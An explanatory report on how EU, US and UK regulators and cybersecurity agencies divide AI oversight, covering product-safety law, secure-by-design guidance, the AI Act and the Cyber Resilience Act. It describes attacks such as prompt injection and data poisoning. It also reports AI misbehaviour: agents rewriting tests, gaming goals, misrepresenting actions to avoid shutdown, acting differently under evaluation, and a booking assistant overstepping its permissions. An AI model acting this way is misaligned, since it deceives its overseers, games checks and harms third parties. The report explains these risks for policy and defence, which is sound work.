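# How Governments Divide AI Oversight Between Product-Safety Regulators and Cybersecurity Agencies

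## What product-safety regulators and cybersecurity agencies do

Most governments oversee artificial intelligence (AI) through public bodies they set up for other purposes. In the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, product-safety regulators and cybersecurity agencies do much of this work. A product-safety regulator sets or enforces the conditions under which a company may sell a product, such as a toy, car, machine tool or medical device. It can order the company to correct the product or take it off the market. A cybersecurity agency helps defend computer systems against attack. It mostly advises, warns and coordinates, and can rarely order a private company to do anything.

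Product-safety regulators and cybersecurity agencies both deal with AI, often in the same product. A surgical robot that relies on AI can injure a patient if its software picks the wrong place to cut, and attackers can also hack into it.

### The tools of product-safety law

The EU is the easiest place to see how product-safety law works, because one common framework covers most types of product. *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (European Commission, 2022), a non-binding handbook to that framework, starts from essential requirements. These legal requirements state the result a maker must achieve, or the hazard it must deal with, and leave the engineering to the maker. For instance, a law might demand that a machine never trap its operator's hand, but not prescribe any particular guard. The maker has to analyse its product's risks, work out which requirements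 apply and document how it meets them. Several laws often apply to one product, and it has to satisfy them all.

Requirements this general are hard to design products around, so European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Authorities presume that a product which follows such a standard meets the requirements it covers, but only after the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Makers may prove compliance some other way. Those who follow the standard are still responsible for any risk that its drafters overlooked.

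The extent of a maker's responsibility depends on what the product is for. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the definitions in the EU's AI Act of 2024, defines an AI system's intended purpose as the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. (The provider is, roughly, the company that develops the system and supplies it under its own name.) The provider therefore determines much of the scope of its own responsibility, but product law also considers how people will predictably use the product. For ordinary products, the European Commission limits this to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". In its example, the maker of a professional machine tool is not responsible when a rental firm hands the tool to untrained consumers.

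The AI Act has its own version of this idea, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers both human behaviour and "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". A provider may therefore have to consider what happens when another company's software sends its system unusual input with no person involved.

The next step is conformity assessment, which shows that a product meets the legal requirements. Depending on the law and the product, the maker does this itself or uses a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to test and certify products. Under some EU laws, a maker that follows a harmonised standard can skip the notified body. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product. The marking is the maker's own statement that the product complies, though shoppers may mistake it for a government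 seal of approval. For cars, the EU instead uses type approval, in which a public authority certifies a vehicle design before anyone may sell vehicles of that type.

All of this has to be complete by the time the product is placed on the market, which is when a company first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU. The European Commission calls this the "most decisive point in time" for the application of the rules. The test applies to each unit rather than to the model, so a unit of an old design that leaves the factory after a new law applies has to meet the new law. Building a product for one's own use, handing over pre-production units for testing, or showing a product under controlled conditions at a trade fair does not normally count as placing it on the market. For AI, legislators also made the rules apply when a system is put into service, which includes supply for the provider's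 own use, so a company that builds an AI recruitment tool only for itself can still fall under the AI Act.

Market surveillance begins after the sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) requires every member state to designate one or more market surveillance authorities to check products. The authorities read the paperwork and, where appropriate, test samples in a laboratory. They choose what to check by risk, considering the hazard, the company's record and consumer complaints. An authority that finds a problem first calls on the company to correct it, and imposes measures if the company fails to act. Withdrawal stops a product in the supply chain from reaching buyers, while recall aims to get it back from people who already have it. When one country's authority finds a product non-compliant, authorities elsewhere in the EU presume that it is unless their own investigation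 shows otherwise.

A sweep in the summer of 2026 illustrates the routine work of product-safety regulators. According to Income Magazine's *Comisia Europeană* (2026), which draws on a Commission statement, national authorities examined nearly 1,700 offers of childcare and sports articles on 35 online marketplaces between May and July, and sent the marketplaces 560 orders over listings that broke the rules. Only 58 per cent of the offers gave all three of the required details: the maker, a responsible person in the EU and the identity of the product. The authorities were checking product information, which is very different from examining the inside of a neural network.

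Market surveillance authorities have stronger powers over AI systems. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists remote monitoring, access to data sets and source code, and penalties. Under the Act, recall also covers disabling a system. A provider's obligations depend on the category. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, the Act bans some practices outright and classifies AI systems as high-risk if they pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk examples include software that sorts job applications and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. The Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their own products.

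The framework may soon change. *European Commission Seeks Views On Strengthening EU Product Safety And Market Rules* (Lloyd-Taylor, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a European Product Act in the third quarter of 2026 to replace both the common product framework and the market surveillance regulation. *Towards the EU Product Act*, from the consumer federation BEUC, describes the act as still "upcoming".

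American regulators use similar tools but with different emphases. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates afterwards. The United Kingdom kept much of the product law it had as an EU member.

### The tools of a cybersecurity agency

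Security specialists usually describe their work as protecting three properties of a system. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information in it. Integrity means that nobody can alter the information or the system without permission. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. Stealing an AI model's files breaches confidentiality, slipping corrupted examples into its training data damages integrity, and flooding the service with requests until it stops responding attacks availability.

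Cybersecurity agencies routinely protect these properties by issuing guidance on how to build, buy and run systems. Much of it now rests on the principle of secure by design, under which makers build security in from the start rather than leaving it to customers. Agencies also publish alerts about new threats. In vulnerability coordination, a researcher reports a flaw in a product, and the agency helps the maker prepare a fix before attackers learn the details. After a break-in, incident responders help the victim contain the damage and restore its systems.

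ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, shows how far this work can expand without the agency gaining the power to give companies orders. Help Net Security's *EU tightens cybersecurity rules for tech supply chains* (2026) describes a January 2026 Commission proposal under which ENISA would keep issuing early warnings, develop an EU-wide approach to vulnerability management and run a single entry point for incident reports. It would also work with Europol and the national response teams to help companies recover from ransomware. These are all services, while the power to give European companies orders lies mostly with national authorities, which supervise important sectors under the EU's NIS2 Directive.

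The clearest example of a cybersecurity agency that issues binding orders is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA's *BOD 16-02* (2016) defines a binding operational directive as "a compulsory direction" to federal executive departments and agencies, based on a 2014 federal information security law. CISA also issues emergency directives when something is already going wrong. The orders listed in its *Cybersecurity Directives* include one in 2017 to remove Kaspersky-branded products, one in 2020 to respond to the compromise of SolarWinds software, and one to deal with a flaw in the widely used Log4j code.

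These orders bind only civilian agencies of the federal executive, and they exclude national security systems and certain military and intelligence systems. When CISA issued a directive on cloud services in December 2024, it could only "urge all organizations" outside that group to follow it. A directive of 10 June 2026, on which security updates to install first, has the same limit. It does not apply to federal contractors, though according to the law firm Wiley's alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), CISA told agencies to review the contracts of companies that run systems for them.

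One law can also combine the two sets of tools. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies the product-safety procedure (essential requirements, conformity assessment, market surveillance) to the cybersecurity of hardware and software.

The table lists the main bodies in the three jurisdictions.

| Body | Legal form | Core task | Can it compel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | |
| CISA | Agency in the Department of Homeland Security | Defends federal civilian networks; helps protect critical infrastructure | Federal civilian agencies, yes; private companies only in narrow matters |
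| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Non-regulatory agency in the Department of Commerce | Develops standards and measurements; houses a centre, known in May 2026 as CAISI, that tests advanced AI models | No |
| FDA | Agency in the Department of Health and Human Services | Oversees medicines and medical devices | Yes, including refusal of market access and recalls |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) | Federal regulatory commission | Oversees the safety of most consumer products | Yes, though companies agree to most recalls voluntarily |
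| NHTSA | Agency in the Department of Transportation | Sets and enforces vehicle safety standards | Yes, including recalls |
| **European Union** | | | |
| ENISA | EU agency | Supports member states on cybersecurity | No |
| AI Office | Part of the European Commission | Supervises general-purpose AI models | Yes, through the Commission's powers |
| National market surveillance authorities | Bodies that each member state designates | Check products and AI systems on the market | Yes, including withdrawal, recall and fines |
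| **United Kingdom** | | | |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Part of the intelligence agency GCHQ | Advises on cybersecurity; supports the response to major incidents | No |
| AI Security Institute | Part of the government's science and technology department | Tests advanced AI models and researches their risks | No |
| Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) | Part of the Department for Business and Trade | Acts as national product regulator | Yes, including withdrawal and recall |

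### Safety, security and a misread road sign

Safety concerns harm from faults, errors and unforeseen conditions, while security concerns harm from people who attack or abuse a system. A brake that wears out too early is a safety problem, and a thief who unlocks the car with a copied radio signal is a security problem. Engineers in the two fields therefore reason differently. A safety engineer can estimate how often a part fails because wear does not depend on the inspection schedule, whereas an attacker can learn the schedule and strike just after an inspection.

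AI makes the distinction harder to apply. Suppose a car's camera system mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, and the car drives straight through a junction. Dirt on the sign might have caused the error, which would make it a familiar safety problem, since signs get dirty and the maker should have allowed for it. The cause could also be a small sticker that somebody put on the sign, with a pattern chosen to fool the software. That would be an attack, even though the attacker never touched the car or its computer and changed none of the system's files.

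The system might also have misread a clean stop sign with no sticker on it. Perhaps nearly every stop sign in the training images stood beside a white line painted across the road, so the system learned to look for the line and gets the sign wrong at a junction without one. Nobody attacked the system and no part broke. An engineer who reads the code will find no faulty instruction either, because the wrong rule is in the numbers that the system acquired in training.

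These cases look identical to the driver, and they may look much the same to an investigator. The European Commission notes that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system took a particular action. The categories can also overlap. If an attacker had planted the misleading images in the training data, the wrong rule would itself be the result of an attack.

### Misalignment and loss of control

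The wrong rule about the white line is a modest example of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developer and operator did not intend, without an attacker having caused it. Misalignment matters more in systems that act by themselves over many steps, such as software agents that write code or send messages. One well-known form is reward hacking, in which a system trained with rewards for a measurable result finds a way to get the reward without doing the job. For example, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program.

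Officials have begun to sort such events. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, proposed two categories. In an AI cybersecurity incident, someone compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. Examples are stolen models, poisoned training data and inputs crafted to mislead, presumably including the sticker. An AI-induced incident is harm from the use or failure of an AI system without any such compromise, such as reward hacking or a criminal's use of a model to help create a bioweapon. The usual division between safety and security would instead treat the bioweapon case as a security matter. The two definitions are provisional and meant for discussion, and NIST planned separate guidance for each category.

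For reporting purposes, the AI Act instead defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, whether or not an attacker was involved. In the European Commission's copy of the definitions, the term covers any incident or malfunction that leads to one of several listed harms, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

A loss-of-control incident is an event in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operator set and the operator cannot promptly stop or correct it. It differs from misalignment because it concerns the operator's ability to intervene, not the origin of the behaviour. If an engineer notices that an agent has rewritten tests and restores them within the hour, the agent was misaligned but the operator kept control. If an intruder hijacks the agent and locks the engineer out, the operator has lost control, even though the agent's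 aims may have been fine.

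## Secure-by-design guidance for AI from the NCSC, CISA and ENISA

In November 2023, the UK's NCSC and the US agency CISA published joint guidelines for companies that build AI systems. Government bodies from 16 other countries, including France, Germany, Nigeria and Singapore, endorsed them. Much of the later guidance builds on these guidelines.

### The 2023 guidelines

The NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* are mainly for providers, including companies that build products on another firm's model. "Provider" has much the same meaning here as in the AI Act. CISA (2023) stressed that the guidelines apply to all types of AI system, not just frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models). Contributors included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, which are among the companies the guidelines are meant for.

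The agencies hold providers responsible for security because users can rarely see enough of a system to judge its risks. A provider that cannot remove a risk should tell users further down the supply chain about it and advise them on using the component securely. Product-safety law rests on similar reasoning, but no authority checks whether providers follow this guidance.

Most of the threats in the guidelines are forms of adversarial machine learning, in which an attacker exploits weaknesses specific to systems that learn from data. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as an email, and the model follows them. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data. Attackers can also craft inputs that a model misclassifies (often called evasion), copy a model by querying it many times, or extract information about its training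 data.

The recommendations cover four stages of a system's life. During design, the provider should work out who might attack the system and what would happen if they succeeded. It should also ask whether the task needs AI at all, and whether a simpler model that people can interpret would be enough. If the AI can trigger actions, such as changing files, the provider should restrict which ones.

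The guidance on development is mostly about knowing what the system contains. Providers should get models, data and software from suppliers they have checked, track versions so they can return to a good one, and document training data, limitations and likely failures.

At deployment, the provider protects the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and prepares for incidents. It also publishes a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short code computed from the file. Anyone can recompute the code to check whether the file has been altered. Before release, the provider runs security tests, including red teaming, in which testers simulate attacks.

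Once the system is running, the provider monitors its inputs and outputs, supplies updates automatically and shares what it learns about vulnerabilities. The provider also retests the system for each major update, because changing the data, model or prompts can change how the whole system behaves.

The agencies' recommendations are voluntary. They describe a provider that already follows them ("You document the creation, operation, and life cycle management…"), and the agencies disclaimed liability for the results.

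### From a UK code to a European standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* made this advice more like a checklist. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published it on 31 January 2025, after a consultation in which 80 per cent of respondents endorsed the approach. It has 13 principles and adds a fifth stage, end of life, when organisations must dispose of models and data securely.

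The code divides responsibility among developers, the system operators who deploy AI in their own infrastructure, and the data custodians who control the data. It does not cover academics who build systems purely for research, and probably does not cover companies that sell models without developing or deploying them. Besides poisoning and prompt injection, the threats include model inversion, where an attacker infers sensitive training data from a model's outputs, and membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in that data.

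Each provision uses "shall" or "should". The UK government defines "shall" as "a requirement for the voluntary Code", so a company must meet the "shall" provisions only if it wants to claim that it follows the code.

Suppose a company trains a customer-service assistant partly on public web pages and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send requests to the model. Three of the code's provisions would affect the company as follows.

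**Public training data (provision 8.2).** The company shall document where its public training data came from, how it obtained the data and how the model uses them. The government's reason is that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. The records should include at least the source, such as the address of each page, and the time of collection. The company would have its collection software log both. If a researcher later reports that someone took over a review site in March and filled it with false text, the company can search the log for pages it copied from that site after the takeover. The provision leaves the company to decide whether the damage justifies retraining the model without those pages, which could be expensive.

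Provision 6.2 requires the company to apply controls that mitigate attacks through the API. The company could cap the number of requests from each customer, look for groups of accounts that send suspiciously similar queries, and withhold details that would help someone train a copy of the model. The code gives rate limiting as an example but no figure, so the company has to find a limit that hinders model theft without cutting off busy customers.

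Under provision 2.6, if a retailer connects the assistant to its order system, the two companies shall give it only the permissions it needs and assess the risks of those permissions. The assistant might be allowed to look up orders and start small refunds, but not to change bank details or open the payroll. Without access to the payroll, it cannot leak it, whether because of a malicious prompt or its own mistake.

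The code can also spread through contracts. Developers and operators should ensure that any outside provider they use also follows the code, so a provider may have to comply to keep a customer.

The UK government intended from the start to turn the code into an international standard. DSIT worked with the NCSC to submit it to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), according to the government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reports that ETSI issued a technical specification in April 2025 that breaks the same 13 principles into 72 items a company can track.

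This became a full European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) follows the UK provisions almost word for word, and one definition still refers to the expectations for developers in "the voluntary Code". ETSI added notes on the AI Act, under which the standard's developers can count as providers and its operators can count as deployers. A companion document explains how to assess whether a system meets the provisions.

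National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse EN 304 223 and withdraw any standards that conflicted with it. The deadline did not oblige developers to follow the standard. A European standard also does not automatically become a harmonised standard, the type that gives products a presumption of compliance with EU law. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), the entry for EN 304 223 in the catalogue of Estonia's standards body, EVS, lists no directive or regulation. This is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that meeting the standard gives developers no formal advantage under the AI Act.

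### Data security and ENISA's framework

On 22 May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK issued *AI Data Security* (2025), which gives more detailed advice on protecting data. It is mostly for organisations that already use AI, especially where the data are sensitive or critical to their work. The measures include encryption, access controls and checks that data are authentic and unaltered.

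The agencies concentrated on three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025). Drift means that the data a system receives in use gradually stop resembling the data it was trained on. For example, a fraud detector might get worse because people start shopping differently. The agencies treat this decline as a data security risk even though nobody has attacked the system.

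The advice has no more legal force than the 2023 guidelines, even for the organisations closest to the agencies that wrote it. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only "encouraged" defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the advice.

ENISA had already published its *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* in June 2023, for national authorities as well as the people who build and use AI. The framework has three layers. The first is ordinary cybersecurity for the computers and networks around an AI system. The second covers measures specific to AI, such as defences against poisoning and evasion, and the third covers measures for particular sectors, such as health or energy. A hospital would therefore secure its network first, then protect its AI system against poisoned scans, and finally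 consider how a wrong result could harm a patient.

The framework is also advisory, and its influence comes through rules written by other bodies. The UK code and the ETSI standard both cite it as a reference for four of their 13 principles, including those on threat assessment and testing.

### Models that misbehave without an attacker

Nearly all of this guidance assumes an attacker who wants to break into, deceive or steal an AI system. Misalignment can occur without an attacker, and the earlier documents address it only marginally.

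In the 2023 guidelines, the agencies tell providers to run security tests before release but put other tests, "such as safety or fairness", out of scope. They do address some problems that may not involve an attack. Providers should consider what would happen if a component "is compromised or behaves unexpectedly", and should watch for natural data drift as well as intrusions. A provider that followed this advice would have a plan for a model that misbehaved but would not have tested how likely that was.

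The UK code and the ETSI standard based on it also focus mainly on attackers, and both define AI security as a subset of cybersecurity. One provision does require systems to withstand "adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure", and the last two can happen without an attacker. Another recommends, but does not require, that operators analyse their logs to check that models still produce the desired outputs. Careful analysis might reveal a coding agent that rewrites its tests to make its code pass, but the provision's examples are drift and poisoning. No provision requires developers to check before release whether training has given a model the wrong aim.

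The agencies changed this for AI agents in 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance with CISA, the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It covers "risks arising from agentic AI behaviour" as well as threats and vulnerabilities, and is for developers, vendors and operators of agents that run on large language models. CISA (2026) released it on 1 May.

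Under the heading "Goal misalignment and unintended behaviour", the guidance gives the example of an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime. The agent disables security updates because they require a restart. This is specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the goal as written but defeats its purpose. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when they appear to be under evaluation, misrepresent their actions to avoid a shutdown, or conceal vulnerabilities they have found.

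Several recommendations assume that an agent might misbehave without outside interference. Developers should use adversarial testing to detect specification gaming. Operators should compare an agent's current objectives with an approved baseline, look for differences between its stated intentions and its actions, and prevent it from writing to the logs of its actions. People, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. For the uptime agent, an operator could require approval for any change to the update settings and raise an alarm if a scheduled update is missed.

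The guidance still partly reflects the older focus on attackers. In its worked scenario for "behaviour risks", a malicious insider asks an agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them. The agent misbehaves only because somebody tricked it. Like its predecessors, the guidance is voluntary. Its bluntest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which many companies will find hard to reconcile with their reasons for buying agents.

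The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had a chance to apply the guidance when it commented on an ABC News report about a small incident in August 2026. An AI assistant booking gym classes for its user made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The agency classed the incident as goal misalignment and specification gaming, and did not mention an attacker.

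The agency advised individuals to give agents only low-risk tasks and to approve the agents' actions. It advised companies that run online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly, much as it might have after a break-in. That advice makes sense for the gym, because it makes little difference to the gym whether a person or software is abusing its booking system. The agency did not announce any action against the assistant's developer. It could explain the incident and help others avoid a repeat, but changing the product was up to the developer.

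There is a good case for cybersecurity agencies to do this work, because a misaligned agent can leave a server as exposed as a careless administrator would, and limited permissions, logs and human approval help in both cases. But finding out why a model acquired the wrong aim takes different expertise, and the agencies acknowledge that methods for evaluating agents are still immature. They recommend borrowing from safety engineering, in particular System Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for harm that arises from the interaction of components even when none of them has broken.

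### The NCSC and the AI Security Institute

In the UK, much of the expertise on why models misbehave is outside the NCSC, in the AI Security Institute. The NCSC's *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard* describes the centre as the national technical authority on cybersecurity but "not a policy department or a regulator". DSIT makes the policy and houses the institute, which studies what advanced models can do and how they behave. A company that wants to stop thieves from copying its model would naturally go to the NCSC. The institute would test whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it tries to evade human control. The two bodies' work overlaps when a model is good at hacking.

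The institute began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Under its founding policy paper, it was to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic research on AI safety and share information. The planned evaluations covered dangerous capabilities, effects on society, the security of the systems and loss of control. The government said the institute would not be a regulator. The institute has depended on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily.

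On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and closer ties with defence and national security bodies, including the NCSC. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although its original plans had listed biased outputs among the social harms.

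Kyle presented this as a renewed focus that left the institute's work unchanged. Ian Hogarth, its chair, agreed that it had focused on security from the start. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, objected to the exclusion of bias. A biased system can harm people by turning them down for a job or a loan, even if nobody has attacked or misused it.

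The institute kept misalignment in its remit despite its new name, so "security" in that name covers more than protection from attackers. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. Yet the institute is not a co-author of the 2026 guidance on agents, which the NCSC signed for the UK.

Neither body can order a developer to fix a model or keep it off the market. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from government. As of early October 2026, the government had not introduced such a bill. Existing laws, such as data protection law and the security rules for connected consumer products,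 still apply to AI in particular settings. But the UK has no general AI statute, and its AI cybersecurity code remains voluntary.

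## Robustness and cybersecurity in the EU AI Act and its technical standards

Much of what the NCSC and its partners only recommend is legally binding in the EU for high-risk AI systems. Article 15 of the AI Act requires these systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to maintain it throughout their lifecycle. The article therefore covers safety and security together, and the provider is responsible for both.

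### What Article 15 requires

Suppose a company sells lifts in which a camera and an AI model check that the doorway is clear before the doors close. EU law requires an independent body to assess lifts, and a failure of this software could injure someone, so the software would be a high-risk AI system.

The European Commission's *Article 15*, which reproduces the official text, covers robustness in paragraph 4. A high-risk system has to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers can use redundancy, such as a backup or a plan for failing safely. If the system continues to learn after sale, the provider also has to deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the input for later operations. For example, if the lift's software often missed small children and then learned from its own recordings, it could get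 even worse at detecting them.

Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires systems to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), adversarial examples (inputs crafted to make a model err), attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws". Model flaws are the only item on this list that does not obviously involve an attacker.

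Paragraph 4 of Article 15, on robustness, applies if dust on the lens hides a passenger from a lift's camera, while paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, applies if someone wears a coat with a pattern designed to hide him from the software. This can confuse engineers, because machine-learning researchers call resistance to such patterns "adversarial robustness", while the Act treats it as cybersecurity. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identified legal challenges and shortcomings in the article and noted that earlier work had paid little attention to either requirement.

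Now suppose the lens is clean and nobody interferes. The company trained the software partly by rewarding short waiting times. The software has learned that closing the doors on slow passengers improves its score, and one day the doors injure somebody.

Paragraph 5 doesn't seem to cover this case, because its main duty concerns unauthorised third parties and none are involved. A lawyer could argue that the reference to "model flaws" covers it, but the paragraph treats those flaws as vulnerabilities, and a vulnerability is normally something an attacker exploits.

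Paragraph 4 fits better, though awkwardly. Closing the doors on a passenger is an error in the ordinary sense. Recital 75, which explains the paragraph, refers to "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour" that results from a system's limitations, and suggests mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it operates outside set boundaries. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties. However, resilience usually means that a sound system keeps working when something else goes wrong. In this lift the system's own aim is wrong, and a backup model trained the same way would close the doors just as early.

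EU legislators apparently believe that the Act covers such behaviour. A recital to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address, separately from poor robustness and vulnerability to attacks. The recital does not connect this risk to any particular article. For the lift, Article 9 is probably more useful than Article 15, because Article 9 requires the provider to look for foreseeable risks to health and safety whatever their cause. Article 14 also requires that people can oversee a high-risk system and, where appropriate, stop it.

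### The link to the Cyber Resilience Act

The lift connects to the company's maintenance server, so it also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), Regulation (EU) 2024/2847. Makers of products that can connect to a device or network must sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, and must fix security flaws throughout a support period. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027.

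Under Article 12 of the CRA, a company doesn't have to prove the cybersecurity of a high-risk AI system twice. The system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act if the system and the company's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet the CRA's essential requirements, and the company's declaration of conformity under the CRA demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. Because of this last condition, a company can't rely on good passwords and encryption alone. Under recital 77 of the AI Act, the company's assessment of cybersecurity risks should also consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks.

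The rule works in only one direction, so compliance with Article 15 does not prove compliance with the CRA. The rule also does not cover accuracy or robustness, so the lift company could have excellent cybersecurity and still break the law because its camera fails in dim light.

Usually the same bodies check compliance with both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). Before sale, the AI Act's conformity assessment procedure also covers the CRA's requirements, and a notified body for the AI system can assess its cybersecurity if the authorities have confirmed that the body has the expertise. However, for some products that the CRA classes as important or critical, such as firewalls, the stricter CRA procedure still applies to the cybersecurity requirements if the AI Act would let makers assess their own products. After sale, the market surveillance authority for the AI Act also enforces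 the CRA for high-risk AI systems. For a lift, this would normally be the authority that already oversees lift safety.

Many high-risk systems cannot use this shortcut. The CRA excludes medical devices, cars and certified aviation products, which have their own cybersecurity rules. It also excludes most software that customers use only as an online service, probably including many tools for sorting job applications. Providers of medical devices and online recruitment tools have to show directly that their systems meet paragraph 5.

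The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed very little here. It added a paragraph to Article 42 of the AI Act that repeats the rule from the CRA. The legislators wanted to make the connection between the two laws more visible, and wrote that the "interplay between the two instruments should not be affected".

### What else the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus had a much larger effect on timing. It delayed the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 15, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The main reasons Parliament and the Council gave were that technical standards and many of the national authorities were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reported that the Omnibus appeared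 in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force three days later, less than a week before the first of the old deadlines.

Under the new dates, Article 15 will apply to Annex III systems nine days before the CRA's main requirements take effect.

The transition rules for high-risk AI treat products already on sale more generously than ordinary EU product law does, because Parliament and the Council applied them to each design rather than each unit. If the lift company lawfully sells one lift of a given type before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling identical lifts afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. That gives companies a reason to launch early. It also makes the meaning of "significant" important for products whose software changes often, since retraining a model can alter its behaviour even when the camera and doors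 stay the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a regulated product is high-risk. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, a program that only decides which lift to send to which floor might no longer be high-risk, but the program that closes the doors still would be.

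By 2 August 2027, the Commission must identify cases in which a product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, and limit the Act's duties in those cases. The Omnibus has already moved machinery from the Act's direct scope to the sectoral law on machinery. The Omnibus also adds a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

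### One injury under two reporting systems

A hypothetical accident shows how the AI Act and the CRA divide the work after something goes wrong. In September 2028 the lift company, which is based in Slovenia, installs a lift of a new design in an office building in Portugal. An intruder exploits a flaw in the remote-maintenance software and alters the AI system's settings, and the doors crush a passenger's arm. The company learns all this at 9 a.m. on Monday 6 November.

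Under Article 14 of the CRA, the company has 24 hours to send an early warning about the exploited vulnerability. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The company sends the reports through a single platform to ENISA and to a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), the national team that helps organisations deal with attacks. It reports to Slovenia's CSIRT because its main establishment is there. The company must also tell affected users about the problem and how to protect themselves.

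Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the company must also send a separate report to the market surveillance authority in Portugal, where the accident happened. The accident counts as a serious incident because it seriously harmed the passenger's health. The company must report it as soon as it establishes that the AI system was reasonably likely to have been involved, and within 15 days. If the passenger had died, the limit would have been 10 days. The building's owner, as the deployer, must also alert the company and the authority if it identifies the incident.

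| | AI Act, Article 73 | CRA, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to report | Serious injury linked to a high-risk AI system | Vulnerability that an attacker has exploited |
| Recipient | Portuguese market surveillance authority | Slovenian CSIRT and ENISA |
| First deadline | As soon as a link is reasonably likely; 21 November at the latest | 9 a.m. on 7 November |
| Next step | Company investigates and corrects the problem | Notification by 9 a.m. on 9 November; final report within 14 days of a fix |
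| Can the recipient order the lift out of service? | Yes | No |

The Portuguese authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures, which could include a recall, and it must notify the Commission immediately. The Slovenian CSIRT passes the warning to its counterparts in other countries where the company sells the lift, and gives market surveillance authorities the information they need. So the cybersecurity bodies would probably hear about the accident first, but the product regulator has the power to stop the lifts.

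The company's security staff will want to patch the lifts as soon as possible, but Article 73 、forbids the company, during its investigation, to change the AI system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause before it has told the authorities. A patch that overwrites the altered settings might destroy the best evidence, so the company would be wise to call the Portuguese authority on the first day rather than take the full 15.

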